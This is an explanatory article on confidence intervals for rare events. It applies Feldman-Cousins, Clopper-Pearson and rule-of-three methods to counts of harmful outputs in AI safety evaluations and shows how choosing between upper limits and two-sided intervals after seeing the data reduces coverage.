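# Feldman-Cousins Intervals for Rare Harmful Outputs in AI Evaluations, and What Switching Between Upper Limits and Two-Sided Intervals Does to Coverage

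## What zero or a few harmful outputs say about the true rate

A Feldman-Cousins interval is a confidence interval for the rate of rare events. Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed it in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (1998) for physics experiments that search for a weak signal and often record few or no events. Researchers can report the result as an upper limit on the rate or as a two-sided interval, which has both a lower and an upper limit. Feldman and Cousins found that choosing between the two after seeing the data can produce intervals that miss the true rate more often than the stated confidence level allows. Their method instead uses a single rule that gives an upper limit at low counts and a two-sided interval at higher ones.

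Teams that test AI systems for harmful behaviour collect the same kind of data. They typically give a model many prompts, and a human or automated grader marks each output as harmful or not. Each graded attempt is a trial, and each trial marked harmful is an event. If 1,000 independent trials produce 0, 1 or 3 events, the team has to state which true rates of harmful output fit that count.

### From a count to a rate

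Write N for the number of trials, k for the number of events and p for the true probability of an event per trial. The observed share, k/N, is 0%, 0.1% or 0.3% in the example. It differs from p because chance enters twice: the team draws its prompts from a larger pool, and the model samples its outputs, so a second run of the same evaluation would usually end with a different count. If the trials are independent and share the same p, the count follows the binomial distribution:

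P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular arrangement of k events among N trials, and the bracket is the number of possible arrangements. At a true rate of 0.1%, the formula predicts no events in 37% of evaluations, one event in another 37%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%. Three teams could therefore test the same model and get 0, 1 and 3 events. An evaluation with no events is also compatible with a range of true rates. Its probability is 37% at a true rate of 0.1%, 14% at 0.2% and 5% at 0.3%.

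When p is small, the binomial probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected count μ = Np, the average number of events over many repetitions of the evaluation. The simpler Poisson distribution then serves as a close approximation:

P(k) ≈ μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

At a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 trials, the binomial probability of zero events is 0.3677 and the Poisson value is 0.3679. With the Poisson approximation, a statistician can work out limits for the expected count, μ, once, and any team can divide them by its own number of trials, N, to get limits on the rate. With 1,000 trials, μ is also the rate per 1,000 outputs.

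### The usual error bar at zero

Most error bars on proportions come from the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With p̂ = k/N for the observed share, the 95% version is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / N )

The formula fails at low counts because it estimates the random spread from the observed share itself. At k = 0 the square root is zero and the interval becomes 0% ± 0%, which implies that harmful outputs never occur, although 1,000 clean trials cannot prove that. The interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30% at k = 1 and from −0.04% to 0.64% at k = 3, so both include impossible negative rates.

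Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, document the same failures in language model evaluations, where several recent works recommend or use the Wald formula. On a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals collapsed to a point and others extended outside the range from 0 to 1. In medicine, Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997) had already noted in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* that the common approximations cannot be applied to a study with no adverse events, and that such studies often reported no interval.

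### The rule of three

A usable bound for k = 0 comes straight from the binomial model. If the true rate is p, the probability that N independent trials all pass without an event is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks as p grows. Choose a small number α, the share of misleading results that the team will tolerate, and find the rate at which a clean run has exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^N = α, and therefore p = 1 − α^(1/N) ≈ −ln(α) / N

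The approximation uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. If the true rate were above this bound, less than a fraction α of evaluations would produce no harmful outputs. The numerator is 3.00 for α = 0.05 and 2.30 for α = 0.10. For 1,000 trials with no harmful outputs, the upper limit is therefore 0.30% at the 95% level and 0.23% at the 90% level. At the 95% limit, a million prompts from the same pool would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs.

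The 95% version is known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, medical authors first discussed it in 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to a wide medical readership in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples is a contrast agent for X-ray imaging, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also discusses. The established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had the reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the report does not show that the new agent is safer.

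Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They recommend the rule for more than 30 observations, although even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. At the sample sizes common in AI evaluations, the approximation error is negligible, and the assumption that trials are independent matters far more.

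### Confidence level and coverage

The 95% figure describes how a method performs over many evaluations. If the team repeated its evaluation many times, with the same model and pool of prompts but fresh samples, each repetition would yield its own count and interval, while the true rate stayed fixed. The method's coverage at that true rate is the share of repetitions whose interval contains it. The confidence level, written 1 − α, is the minimum coverage that the team claims. Under the definition in the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference review for particle physicists, coverage must be at least the confidence level for every possible true value.

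A method undercovers at a given true rate if its coverage there is below the stated confidence level, and overcovers if its coverage is above that level. Feldman and Cousins regard significant undercoverage as a serious flaw. They regard overcoverage as a lesser flaw that makes a method less able to rule out wrong values. They use α for the confidence level itself.

In the running example, the 95% upper limit per 1,000 outputs is 3.00 after no events, 4.74 after one, and higher after more. If the true rate is 4 per 1,000, the limit is too low only when a run has no events, which happens in 1.8% of repetitions, so coverage is about 98%. At a true rate of 2 per 1,000, no possible count leads to a miss, and coverage is 100%. Just above 3.00 per 1,000, coverage is at its minimum of 95%. Events come in whole numbers, so the method cannot miss exactly 5% of the time at every true rate, and some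 overcoverage is unavoidable.

By this standard the Wald interval does badly with rare events. At a true rate of 1 per 1,000, the 37% of evaluations that end with no events report an interval of zero width at zero, which does not contain the true rate. Coverage is about 63%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that for any fixed number of trials, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate approaches zero. A larger sample does not reliably improve coverage. They calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial moves the upper end of the interval for a single event to just below 0.5%, so the 15% of evaluations that end with one event now report intervals that miss the true rate.

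Bowyer and colleagues report a smaller shortfall, with nominal 95% intervals covering the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 trials. That figure is an average over simulated true rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so very few were close to zero. It is informative for a benchmark of moderate difficulty, but it greatly understates the problem for harmful outputs that occur at a rate of one in a thousand.

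### What a 95% interval does not mean

In "0 to 0.30%, at 95% confidence", the 95% describes the method that generated the interval. If the team repeated the evaluation many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0 and 0.30%, because once the team has calculated its interval, the true rate is either inside or outside it. The Particle Data Group states that the coverage probability "is not meaningful for a fixed interval".

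To assign a probability to the rate itself, a team needs a prior, a distribution that expresses what it believed before the run. Winkler and colleagues show how much the result depends on this choice. With a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the 167 clean patients give a 95% probability that the risk is below about 1.8%, almost exactly the rule of three. But before any data, this prior also gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction, which no radiologist believes. With a prior centred on the risk of the old agent, the same data give a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%. Feldman and Cousins accept that a personal prior is the right tool for making decisions, but for publishing a result they prefer confidence intervals, which depend only on the data and the probability model.

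Another mistake is to read the interval as a forecast of future scores. The lay summary of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* describes a 95% interval as the range that would contain the score in 95% of repeated runs, although the paper itself gives the correct definition. In the running example, if the true rate were 0.25%, the interval from 0 to 0.30% would contain it, yet about 46% of repeated evaluations would record three or more events, an observed share of 0.3% or higher.

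### Upper limit or two-sided interval

An upper limit bounds how high the rate could be. In at most a share α of repeated evaluations, the true rate lies above the limit. This suits a team that must show that harmful outputs are rarer than some threshold. A two-sided interval also gives a lower bound, which matters if the team wants to establish that a problem is real or compare the rate with an earlier model's. The standard version is the central interval, where the true rate lies above the interval in at most a share α/2 of repeated evaluations and below it in at most α/2. Statisticians call it the Clopper-Pearson interval for binomial counts and the Garwood interval for Poisson counts.

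Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves much better than Wald. That advice needs some caution for rare events. Brown and colleagues, who recommend Wilson as one of two options for samples of 40 or fewer, found that its coverage drops sharply at some rates very close to 0 and 1.

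The table gives the results for the running example as rates per 1,000 outputs, all at the 95% level. The last two columns use the Poisson formulas.

| Events in 1,000 trials | Wald interval | One-sided upper limit | Central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 4.74 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 3 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 7.75 | 0.62 to 8.77 |

The two conventions give different upper bounds even when a run produces no harmful outputs. The upper limit is 3.00/N, while the central interval ends at 3.69/N because it allows only a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below the true rate, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^N = 0.025. The other 2.5% is for intervals that lie entirely above the true rate, which cannot happen when the interval starts at zero. With N = 1,000, a team that saw no harmful outputs can therefore report "at most 0.30%" or "between 0 and 0.37%". Both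 are correct at 95% confidence, provided the team chose the convention before the run.

Now suppose the team chooses what to report after seeing the count. If it sees no harmful outputs, it reports the upper limit, which is lower than the top of the central interval. If it sees several, it reports the central interval. Let the true rate be 3.5 per 1,000. After a count of zero, the team's limit of 3.00 is too low, whereas the central interval would have included 3.5. After an unusually high count, the central interval can lie entirely above 3.5, whereas an upper limit can't miss in that direction. The team's reports can therefore miss on either side, and neither method's 95% guarantee applies to the mixture. Feldman and Cousins call this switching "flip-flopping" and show that it brings coverage below the stated level for some true rates.

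## Building a confidence belt

The 95% guarantees of the upper limit and the central interval both follow from a construction that Jerzy Neyman published in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). One step of his argument fails if a team chooses between the limit and the interval after seeing its count.

The binomial formula gives the probability of each possible count for an assumed rate, but a team knows the count and wants the rate. Neyman's solution is to apply the formula to every possible rate and then find which rates are compatible with the observed count.

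### Neyman's procedure

The first three steps take place before the evaluation and the last one after it.

1. Assume a value for the true rate and calculate the probability of each possible count.
2. Choose a set of counts whose total probability is at least the confidence level, 1 − α. This set is the acceptance region for that rate.
3. Repeat this for every possible rate. The acceptance regions together form the confidence belt.
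4. After the evaluation, keep every rate whose acceptance region contains the observed count. These rates form the confidence interval.

On a graph with counts on the horizontal axis and rates on the vertical axis, each acceptance region is a horizontal row of points. A vertical line drawn at the observed count crosses some of these rows, and the rates of those rows make up the interval. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, recalls that he understood textbook remarks about a belt "constructed horizontally" but "read vertically" only after he had understood the construction. Many textbooks draw only the belt's outline, which hides the rows.

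Step 2 allows more than one acceptance region for the same expected count. Suppose the true expected count is 3.5, a rate of 0.35% in 1,000 trials. The Poisson formula gives a probability of 3.0% for no events, 10.6% for one, 18.5% for two and 21.6% for three. The probabilities then fall to 1.7% for eight events and 1.0% for nine or more. All counts of one or more form an acceptance region with a total probability of 97.0%, and the counts from 0 to 8 form another with 99.0%. A team needs an ordering rule to decide which counts enter first, and different rules lead to different intervals.

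Cousins describes the interval as the set of rates for which the observed count would not be extreme, where the ordering rule defines "extreme". Equivalently, a rate lies inside the 95% interval exactly when a hypothesis test of that rate at the 5% level, with the same ordering rule, would not reject it.

### Why the coverage follows

The proof takes three lines. Let p be the true rate and A(p) its acceptance region.

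- The team built A(p) in step 2 so that, when the true rate is p, the count falls in A(p) with a probability of at least 1 − α.
- By step 4, the interval contains p exactly when the count falls in A(p).
- The interval therefore contains p with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The team does not need to know the true rate p, because it built an acceptance region with the required probability for every possible rate.

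The first line requires the acceptance regions to be independent of the data, because it treats A(p) as a fixed set and the count as random. Suppose a team has two belts and uses one after low counts and the other after high counts. Its interval contains p if a low count falls in the first belt's region for p, or if a high count falls in the second belt's region for p. These counts form a third region, which the team never checked and whose total probability may be below 95%. Feldman and Cousins therefore let the acceptance regions be chosen freely, as long as the data do not influence the choice.

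In June 2004, StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, began giving certain results a special one-sided treatment. It dropped this treatment in August 2007 because the intervals no longer had 95% coverage for some true values. It now tells users to choose between one-sided and two-sided intervals beforehand.

The proof also relies on the probability model being correct. If the trials are not independent, the binomial formula gives the wrong probabilities in step 1, and a region that appears to contain 95% of the probability may contain less.

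The confidence level holds even if the true rate changes from one evaluation to the next. Neyman imagined a statistician who works on a thousand different estimation problems, each with its own unknown value and probability model. If every interval has a 99% confidence level, about 99% of the intervals will contain the true value in the long run. He also described a check that readers could carry out with a printed table of random numbers. It involved 75% intervals for 400 problems, with true values of 1, 2, 10, 20 and 30 in any mixture. He expected between 69% and 81% of the intervals to contain the true value. A laboratory that tests many models for many kinds of harm is in a similar position, and the confidence level applies to its whole series of reports.

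### The one-sided and central belts

The one-sided belt ranks larger counts ahead of smaller ones, so for each expected count μ it excludes as many of the lowest counts as possible while keeping their total probability at or below 5%. When μ is below 3.00, a count of zero has a probability above 5%, so the acceptance region includes every count. The region excludes zero when μ is between 3.00 and 4.74, and both zero and one when μ is between 4.74 and 6.30.

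The team reads the limits from the other direction. A count of zero belongs to the acceptance regions of all expected counts up to 3.00, so the interval for k = 0 runs from 0 to 3.00. For one event it ends at 4.74, and for two at 6.30. In general, the upper limit U for k events solves one equation:

P(k or fewer events, if μ = U) = α

For k = 0 this is e^(−U) = 0.05, which gives the rule of three.

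The central belt leaves out counts at both ends, with a total probability of at most 2.5% at each. Its intervals have a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

P(k or more events, if μ = L) = α/2

P(k or fewer events, if μ = U) = α/2

At k = 0 the lower limit is zero. Finding the other limits requires either trial and error or the link between the Poisson and chi-square distributions. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives L as half the α/2 quantile of a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and U as half the 1 − α/2 quantile with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. Any statistics package can compute these quantiles. For six events, the formulas give an interval from 2.20 to 13.06.

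Garwood (1936), in *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution*, published an early table of such limits, calculated for his 1934 doctoral thesis. His 5% upper limits for zero, one and two events are the values 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 given above.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, had already treated the binomial case, with charts from which readers could take the limits for a proportion. Their interval is the central belt with the binomial formula in place of the Poisson formula in step 1. The equations keep the same form:

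P(k or more events in N trials, if p = L) = α/2

P(k or fewer events in N trials, if p = U) = α/2

The table converts both belts into rates for 1,000 trials at the 95% level and adds the Clopper-Pearson interval.

| Events | One-sided belt, expected count | Central belt, expected count | One-sided belt, rate | Central belt, rate | Clopper-Pearson, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0.300% | 0 to 0.369% | 0 to 0.368% |
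| 1 | 0 to 4.74 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0 to 0.474% | 0.0025% to 0.557% | 0.0025% to 0.556% |
| 2 | 0 to 6.30 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0 to 0.630% | 0.024% to 0.722% | 0.024% to 0.721% |

The Poisson formula gives upper limits that are higher than the binomial ones by less than 0.3% of their value. For a few hundred trials or more with a handful of events, either formula works. With 20 trials, a team should use the binomial one.

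If an evaluation finds one harmful output in 1,000 and the grader was right, the true rate must be above zero, but the lower limit is only 1 in 40,000. At that rate, an evaluation of this size would find one or more harmful outputs 2.5% of the time.

### Whole counts and saw-tooth coverage

Step 2 requires a probability of at least 1 − α because the probabilities of whole counts rarely add up to exactly 95%. At an expected count of 3.5, the counts from 0 to 6 have a total probability of 93.5%, and adding 7 raises it to 97.3%. A strict belt always includes the extra count, so it overcovers at most true rates.

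The amount of overcoverage changes with the true rate. For the one-sided 95% limit, coverage drops from 100% to 95% at an expected count of 3.00, where a count of zero becomes a miss. Coverage then climbs, because zero becomes less likely as the expected count grows, and reaches 99.1% just below 4.74. At 4.74 a count of one also becomes a miss, and coverage falls back to 95%. A plot of coverage against the true rate is therefore a sawtooth. Garwood drew the corresponding error curves, with their jumps, in his original paper, and called the stated limits on the error "very conservative".

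The central belt's coverage has one set of jumps for each end of the interval. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* works through them for the 95% level. The upper end is never below 3.69, so it cannot be too low when the true expected count is less than 3.69. The interval then misses the true value only if its lower end is too high, which happens in at most 2.5% of evaluations. Coverage is 98.7% just below 3.69 and drops to 96.2% just above it. The two ends reach their maximum error at different expected counts, so coverage always stays above 95%.

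In an evaluation with 1,000 trials, an expected count of harmful outputs below 3.69 means a true rate below 0.37%. For every such rate, the nominal 95% central interval has at least 97.5% coverage.

Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, examined how far the coverage of many kinds of binomial interval departs from the stated level. Many of their plots use the 68.27% level, which physicists favour because it corresponds to one standard deviation. They describe the overcoverage of Clopper-Pearson as severe, especially with few trials. For example, with 10 trials and a true rate of 10%, the nominal 68% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate whenever zero, one or two events occur, which happens 93% of the time.

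They also report a result by Angus and Schafer. The coverage of a Clopper-Pearson interval can be as high as 1 − α/2 at some true rates, and it is at least that high at every true rate if

N < 1 − ln(α) / ln(2)

At the 95% level the right-hand side is 5.3, so the result applies to evaluations with up to five trials. The reason is the same as for rare harms. With five trials, the interval for zero events ends at 52.2%, so an interval can lie entirely below the true rate only if that rate is above 52.2%. The interval for five events starts at 47.8%, so an interval can lie entirely above the true rate only if that rate is below 47.8%. No true rate meets both conditions, so each rate can be missed on one side at most, and the 2.5% allowance for the other side goes unused. As N grows, this effect disappears for moderate rates but persists for rates close to zero.

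Statisticians disagree about whether guaranteed coverage justifies longer intervals. Brown and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wasteful and accept some undercoverage in return for shorter ones. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulatory authorities insist on intervals with guaranteed coverage. In *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, Porter (2025) compares conventional and newer methods on a list of desirable properties and recommends Garwood's intervals for describing a count. Feldman and Cousins argue that a team that wants more protection than a 95% interval gives should state a higher confidence level.

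Cousins and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging coverage over many possible true rates, which makes the saw-tooth look smaller. A model has one true rate for a given pool of prompts, so good coverage at other rates does not make up for poor coverage at that one. The coverage figure from Bowyer and colleagues is an average of this kind.

A technique called randomisation removes the saw-tooth. The team adds a random number between 0 and 1 to its count and builds the belt for the resulting continuous quantity, whose probabilities can add up to exactly 95%. But two teams with identical data would publish different intervals. Cousins and colleagues note that hardly anyone uses the technique outside theoretical discussions, and Porter advises against it because the random number adds nothing useful to the description of the result.

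### The choice of ordering rule

The coverage proof works for any acceptance regions that reach the confidence level, so it does not determine which ones to use. Neyman gave an example in which a statistician draws two numbers at random from the range between 0 and an unknown maximum, and wants a 75% interval for the maximum. One belt uses the sum of the two numbers and another uses the larger of them. If the numbers are 0.1 and 1.9, the first belt gives an interval from 1.33 to 4 and the second gives 1.9 to 3.8. Both belts have exactly 75% coverage, but the second always gives a shorter interval, which never includes a maximum below a number already drawn.

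Neyman also tried a third belt, which accepts a maximum if both numbers exceed about 13% of it. Its acceptance regions also have the required probability, but no maximum fits the numbers 0.1 and 1.9, so their interval is empty. He rejected this belt because he required every possible observation to fall into at least one acceptance region.

The obvious way to get short acceptance regions for counts is to add the most probable count first, then the next most probable, until their total probability reaches the confidence level. Theodore Sterne proposed this for the binomial distribution in 1954, and Edwin Crow published a variant in 1956. Crow and Gardner applied the idea to Poisson counts. The table compares the plain version of the rule with the two belts above at the 95% level. Each cell gives the acceptance region and its total probability, which is the coverage at that expected count.

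| True expected count | One-sided belt | Central belt | Most probable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all counts, 100% | 0 to 3, 98.1% | 0 to 3, 98.1% |
| 2 | all counts, 100% | 0 to 5, 98.3% | 0 to 5, 98.3% |
| 3.5 | 1 or more, 97.0% | 0 to 8, 99.0% | 0 to 7, 97.3% |
| 5 | 2 or more, 96.0% | 1 to 10, 98.0% | 1 to 9, 96.1% |

At the two higher expected counts, the most-probable-first rule needs one fewer count than the central belt and has less overcoverage, because it limits only the total probability of counts outside the acceptance region, not the probability on each side. Feldman and Cousins calculated that in Crow and Gardner's 90% belt, the probability of a count below the acceptance region varies from 1.8% to 8.9% depending on the true expected count, and the probability of a count above it varies from 1.1% to 7.8%, though the total stays within 10%. A reader therefore cannot treat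 the upper end of such an interval as a 95% upper limit, the way they could with a 90% central interval.

Short acceptance regions do not guarantee a short interval for every count. Under the plain rule, a count of zero stays in the acceptance region until the expected count reaches 3.76, so the interval for k = 0 is slightly longer than the central interval, which ends at 3.69. A region can sometimes be shifted without making it longer. At an expected count of 3.5, the counts from 1 to 8 have a total probability of 96.0%, so they could replace the counts from 0 to 7, a region of the same length. Shifting the regions upwards wherever their length allows lowers the upper limit for zero events from 3.76 to 3.29 and preserves the coverage guarantee.

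Cousins and colleagues describe a long series of attempts to find the best adjustment, none of which has won general acceptance. Counting rules of this kind can also produce gaps, where an interval includes two rates but omits some rates between them. The usual remedy is to fill the gap, which can only raise coverage. For intervals that need not be central, Cousins and colleagues prefer the Feldman-Cousins rule, which orders counts by a ratio of likelihoods instead of by their probability alone.

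## How switching after seeing the result changes coverage

Neyman's proof requires a team to fix its acceptance regions before it sees the data. Feldman and Cousins illustrate what happens otherwise with an imaginary researcher, Physicist X, who measures a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a mass. The measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so the result can still be negative.

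Physicist X wants 90% confidence and chooses the form of the report from the result:

- If the result is below 3, which is three standard deviations above zero, X reports a 90% upper limit, equal to the result plus 1.28. X treats negative results as zero, so the limit is never below 1.28.
- If the result is 3 or more, X reports a 90% central interval, from 1.64 below the result to 1.64 above it.

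Each formula is correct when used alone. In a normal distribution, 10% of results fall more than 1.28 standard deviations below the true value. 5% fall more than 1.64 standard deviations below it, and another 5% fall more than 1.64 above it.

### The acceptance region of a mixed belt

Suppose the true value is 2.0. If the result is below 3, Physicist X reports an upper limit, which contains 2.0 when the result is at least 0.72. If the result is 3 or more, Physicist X reports a central interval, which contains 2.0 when the result is at most 3.64. The acceptance region for 2.0 therefore runs from 0.72 to 3.64. Its lower edge comes from the upper-limit belt and leaves out 10% of results, and its upper edge comes from the central belt and leaves out 5%, so the coverage is 85%.

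The same sum applies to every true value between 1.36 and 4.28. For smaller true values, a result that is 1.64 too high is still below 3, so X reports an upper limit, which is still above the true value. For larger true values, a result that is 1.28 too low is still above 3, so X reports a central interval, which allows for a larger error. Coverage is 99.9% at a true value of zero and falls to 95.7% at 1.28. Just above 1.28 it drops by ten percentage points, because every negative result gives the same upper limit of 1.28, which is then too low. Coverage reaches 85% at 1.36, stays there until 4.28, and recovers to 90% by 4.64.

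Feldman and Cousins found the same loss in a simulated search for neutrino oscillations, in which neutrinos change from one type into another. In one method, the researcher calculates a two-sided interval for the strength of the effect at each possible value of a second parameter, and this gave exactly 90% coverage. When they changed the method so that the researcher reports an upper limit unless the signal exceeds three standard deviations, coverage fell to as low as 85%.

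### The lowest possible coverage

The loss of coverage is bounded for any team that chooses between a one-sided upper limit and a central interval, both at confidence level 1 − α. The reported interval can miss the true rate by falling entirely below it or entirely above it.

An interval can miss the true rate because its upper end is too low. An upper limit is too low in at most a share α of evaluations. The upper end of the central interval is higher than the upper limit for the same count, so whenever it is too low, the upper limit would have been too low as well. This kind of miss therefore has a probability of at most α, however the team chooses between the two.

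The lower end can exceed the true rate only when the evaluator reports the central interval, because the lower end is otherwise zero. The central interval's lower end is too high in at most a fraction α/2 of evaluations.

The two kinds of miss add up to at most 1.5α, so:

coverage ≥ 1 − 1.5α

Coverage after switching is at least 85% for a nominal 90%, 92.5% for a nominal 95% and 98.5% for a nominal 99%. These bounds hold wherever the team sets the threshold, and even if it has no threshold. They require both intervals to come from the same count, so they don't apply if the team reruns the evaluation and picks a result.

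Biller and Oser (2014), in *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, derive the same figure for a signal exactly at the threshold, where about half of all results are high enough to be reported as a central interval and the rest are reported as an upper limit. The central interval misses the true value for a fraction α of the higher results and the upper limit misses it for a fraction 2α of the lower ones, so the average miss rate is 1.5α.

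Writing the switching policy down in advance does not restore the stated coverage. Even if Physicist X's policy had been in the experiment's protocol, the acceptance region for a true value of 2.0 would still have contained only 85% of results. A team has to commit beforehand to the same form of report for every possible count.

Each end of the reported interval keeps its own guarantee, with or without switching. At the 95% level, the upper end is too low in at most 5% of evaluations, and the lower end is too high in at most 2.5%. A team that claims only that the rate of harmful output is below the reported upper end can therefore still do so with 95% confidence. Switching invalidates the claim that the interval as a whole contains the true rate in 95% of evaluations.

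### Switching on a count of harmful outputs

Under the 0-only rule, a team reports a 95% upper limit after a clean run and a 95% central interval after any other run. This differs from always reporting the central interval only after a clean run, when the upper end is an expected count of 3.00 instead of 3.69. Coverage can therefore differ only when the true expected count is between 3.00 and 3.69, because the interval reported after a clean run no longer contains it.

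Just above 3.00, the team's report misses the true value after a clean run or after eight or more events. The central interval for seven events starts at 2.81 and still contains 3.00, but the one for eight events starts at 3.45. The sum is:

- probability of no events: 5.00%
- probability of eight or more events: 1.18%
- coverage: 100% − 5.00% − 1.18% = 93.82%

With 1,000 trials, this corresponds to a true rate of about 0.30%. If the team repeated its evaluation 10,000 times, about 500 runs would have no events and give an upper limit slightly below the true rate. Another 118 or so would have eight or more events and give an interval that starts at 0.345% or higher. The reported range would therefore miss the true rate in about 618 runs, more than the 500 that a 95% confidence level allows. The exact binomial formula also gives 93.8% coverage.

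As the expected count rises from 3.00, runs with no events become rarer and runs with eight or more become more common. These changes nearly cancel, so coverage stays between 93.8% and 94.4%. At 3.45, the interval for eight events begins to include the true value, and coverage jumps to 95.9%. The 0-only rule therefore undercovers only for expected counts between 3.00 and 3.45, or true rates between 0.300% and 0.345% in an evaluation with 1,000 trials.

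A more cautious team might regard a single event as a possible fluke and report an upper limit after one event as well. Under this 0-or-1 rule, the upper end after one event is 4.74 instead of 5.57, which creates a second range with low coverage. Just above 4.74, the sum is:

- probability of no events or one event: 5.00%
- probability of ten or more events: 2.35%
- coverage: 100% − 5.00% − 2.35% = 92.65%

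Coverage then stays below 95% until the expected count reaches 5.49. The first drop, at 3.00, remains because the team reports the same result after a run with no events under both rules. If the team also reports an upper limit after two events, coverage drops a third time, to 93.7%, just above 6.30.

The table compares both rules with the two methods that do not switch, all at a nominal 95%. The rows for 3.0 and 4.75 lie just above 2.996 and 4.744, the two points where coverage drops.

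| True expected count | Always upper limit | Always central interval | 0-only rule | 0-or-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 2.9 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 3.0 | 95.0% | 98.8% | **93.8%** | **93.8%** |
| 3.25 | 96.1% | 98.2% | **94.3%** | **94.3%** |
| 3.5 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
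| 4 | 98.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 4.75 | 95.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% | **92.7%** |
| 5 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | **94.6%** |
| 5.25 | 96.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% | **94.8%** |
| 6 | 98.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 7 | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 8 | 95.8% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

Both rules are harmless when the expected count is below 3.00, and they have the same coverage as the central interval when it is above 5.57. But a team cannot use this to justify switching, because it does not know its expected count. A run with no harmful outputs is compatible with expected counts above and below 3.00.

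### How whole counts absorb part of the loss

Coverage under the 0-only rule falls to 93.8%, which is above the general argument's floor of 92.5% because the central belt overcovers. Just above an expected count of 3.00, the belt may exclude high counts with a total probability of up to 2.5%. Seven or more events have a probability of 3.3%, so the belt must include seven and exclude only eight or more, which have a probability of 1.18%. The unused 1.3 percentage points offset part of the coverage lost by switching.

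How much of the allowance goes unused depends on where the steps between whole counts fall. Just above 4.74, the probability of ten or more events is 2.35%, nearly the full allowance, and coverage is within 0.2 points of the floor. Physicist X's measurements are continuous, so none of the allowance goes unused and coverage in that case is exactly 85%. The next table gives the lowest coverage of each rule at two confidence levels.

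| Rule | Nominal level | Expected count, just above | Upper end too low | Lower end too high | Coverage | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-only | 95% | 3.00 | 5.00% | 1.18% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| 0-or-1 | 95% | 4.74 | 5.00% | 2.35% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| 0-only | 90% | 2.30 | 10.00% | 3.01% | 87.0% | 85% |
| 0-or-1 | 90% | 3.89 | 10.00% | 4.48% | 85.5% | 85% |

At the 90% level, the upper limit for a run with no harmful outputs is 2.30 expected harmful outputs, while the central interval for the same run ends at 3.00. Suppose an evaluator reports the upper limit when the count is 0 and the central interval otherwise. The reported interval then contains the true expected count less than 90% of the time when that count is between 2.30 and 2.61.

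### The dispute over how much it matters

The critics of Feldman and Cousins arrive at the same 85%. They disagree about its importance and about what has gone wrong.

Biller and Oser call the effect a small statistical bias. It is largest in borderline cases and shrinks as the signal gets weaker or stronger. Its size is similar to the variation in coverage that already occurs because counts are whole numbers, and it is often much smaller than the effects of other problems, such as uncertain measurement errors or searching for a signal in many places at once. They add that physicists rarely take a published interval at face value and often reanalyse the data or combine them with other results.

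Biller and Oser also see a good reason to switch. Physicists usually want an upper limit at 90% or 95% confidence when a result is consistent with no signal, but they claim a discovery only if they can rule out zero at a much higher level, typically three standard deviations or more. A single rule that sets the form of the interval for every count, like Feldman and Cousins's, does not allow for this second standard. Biller and Oser would let researchers choose the type of interval according to its scientific relevance.

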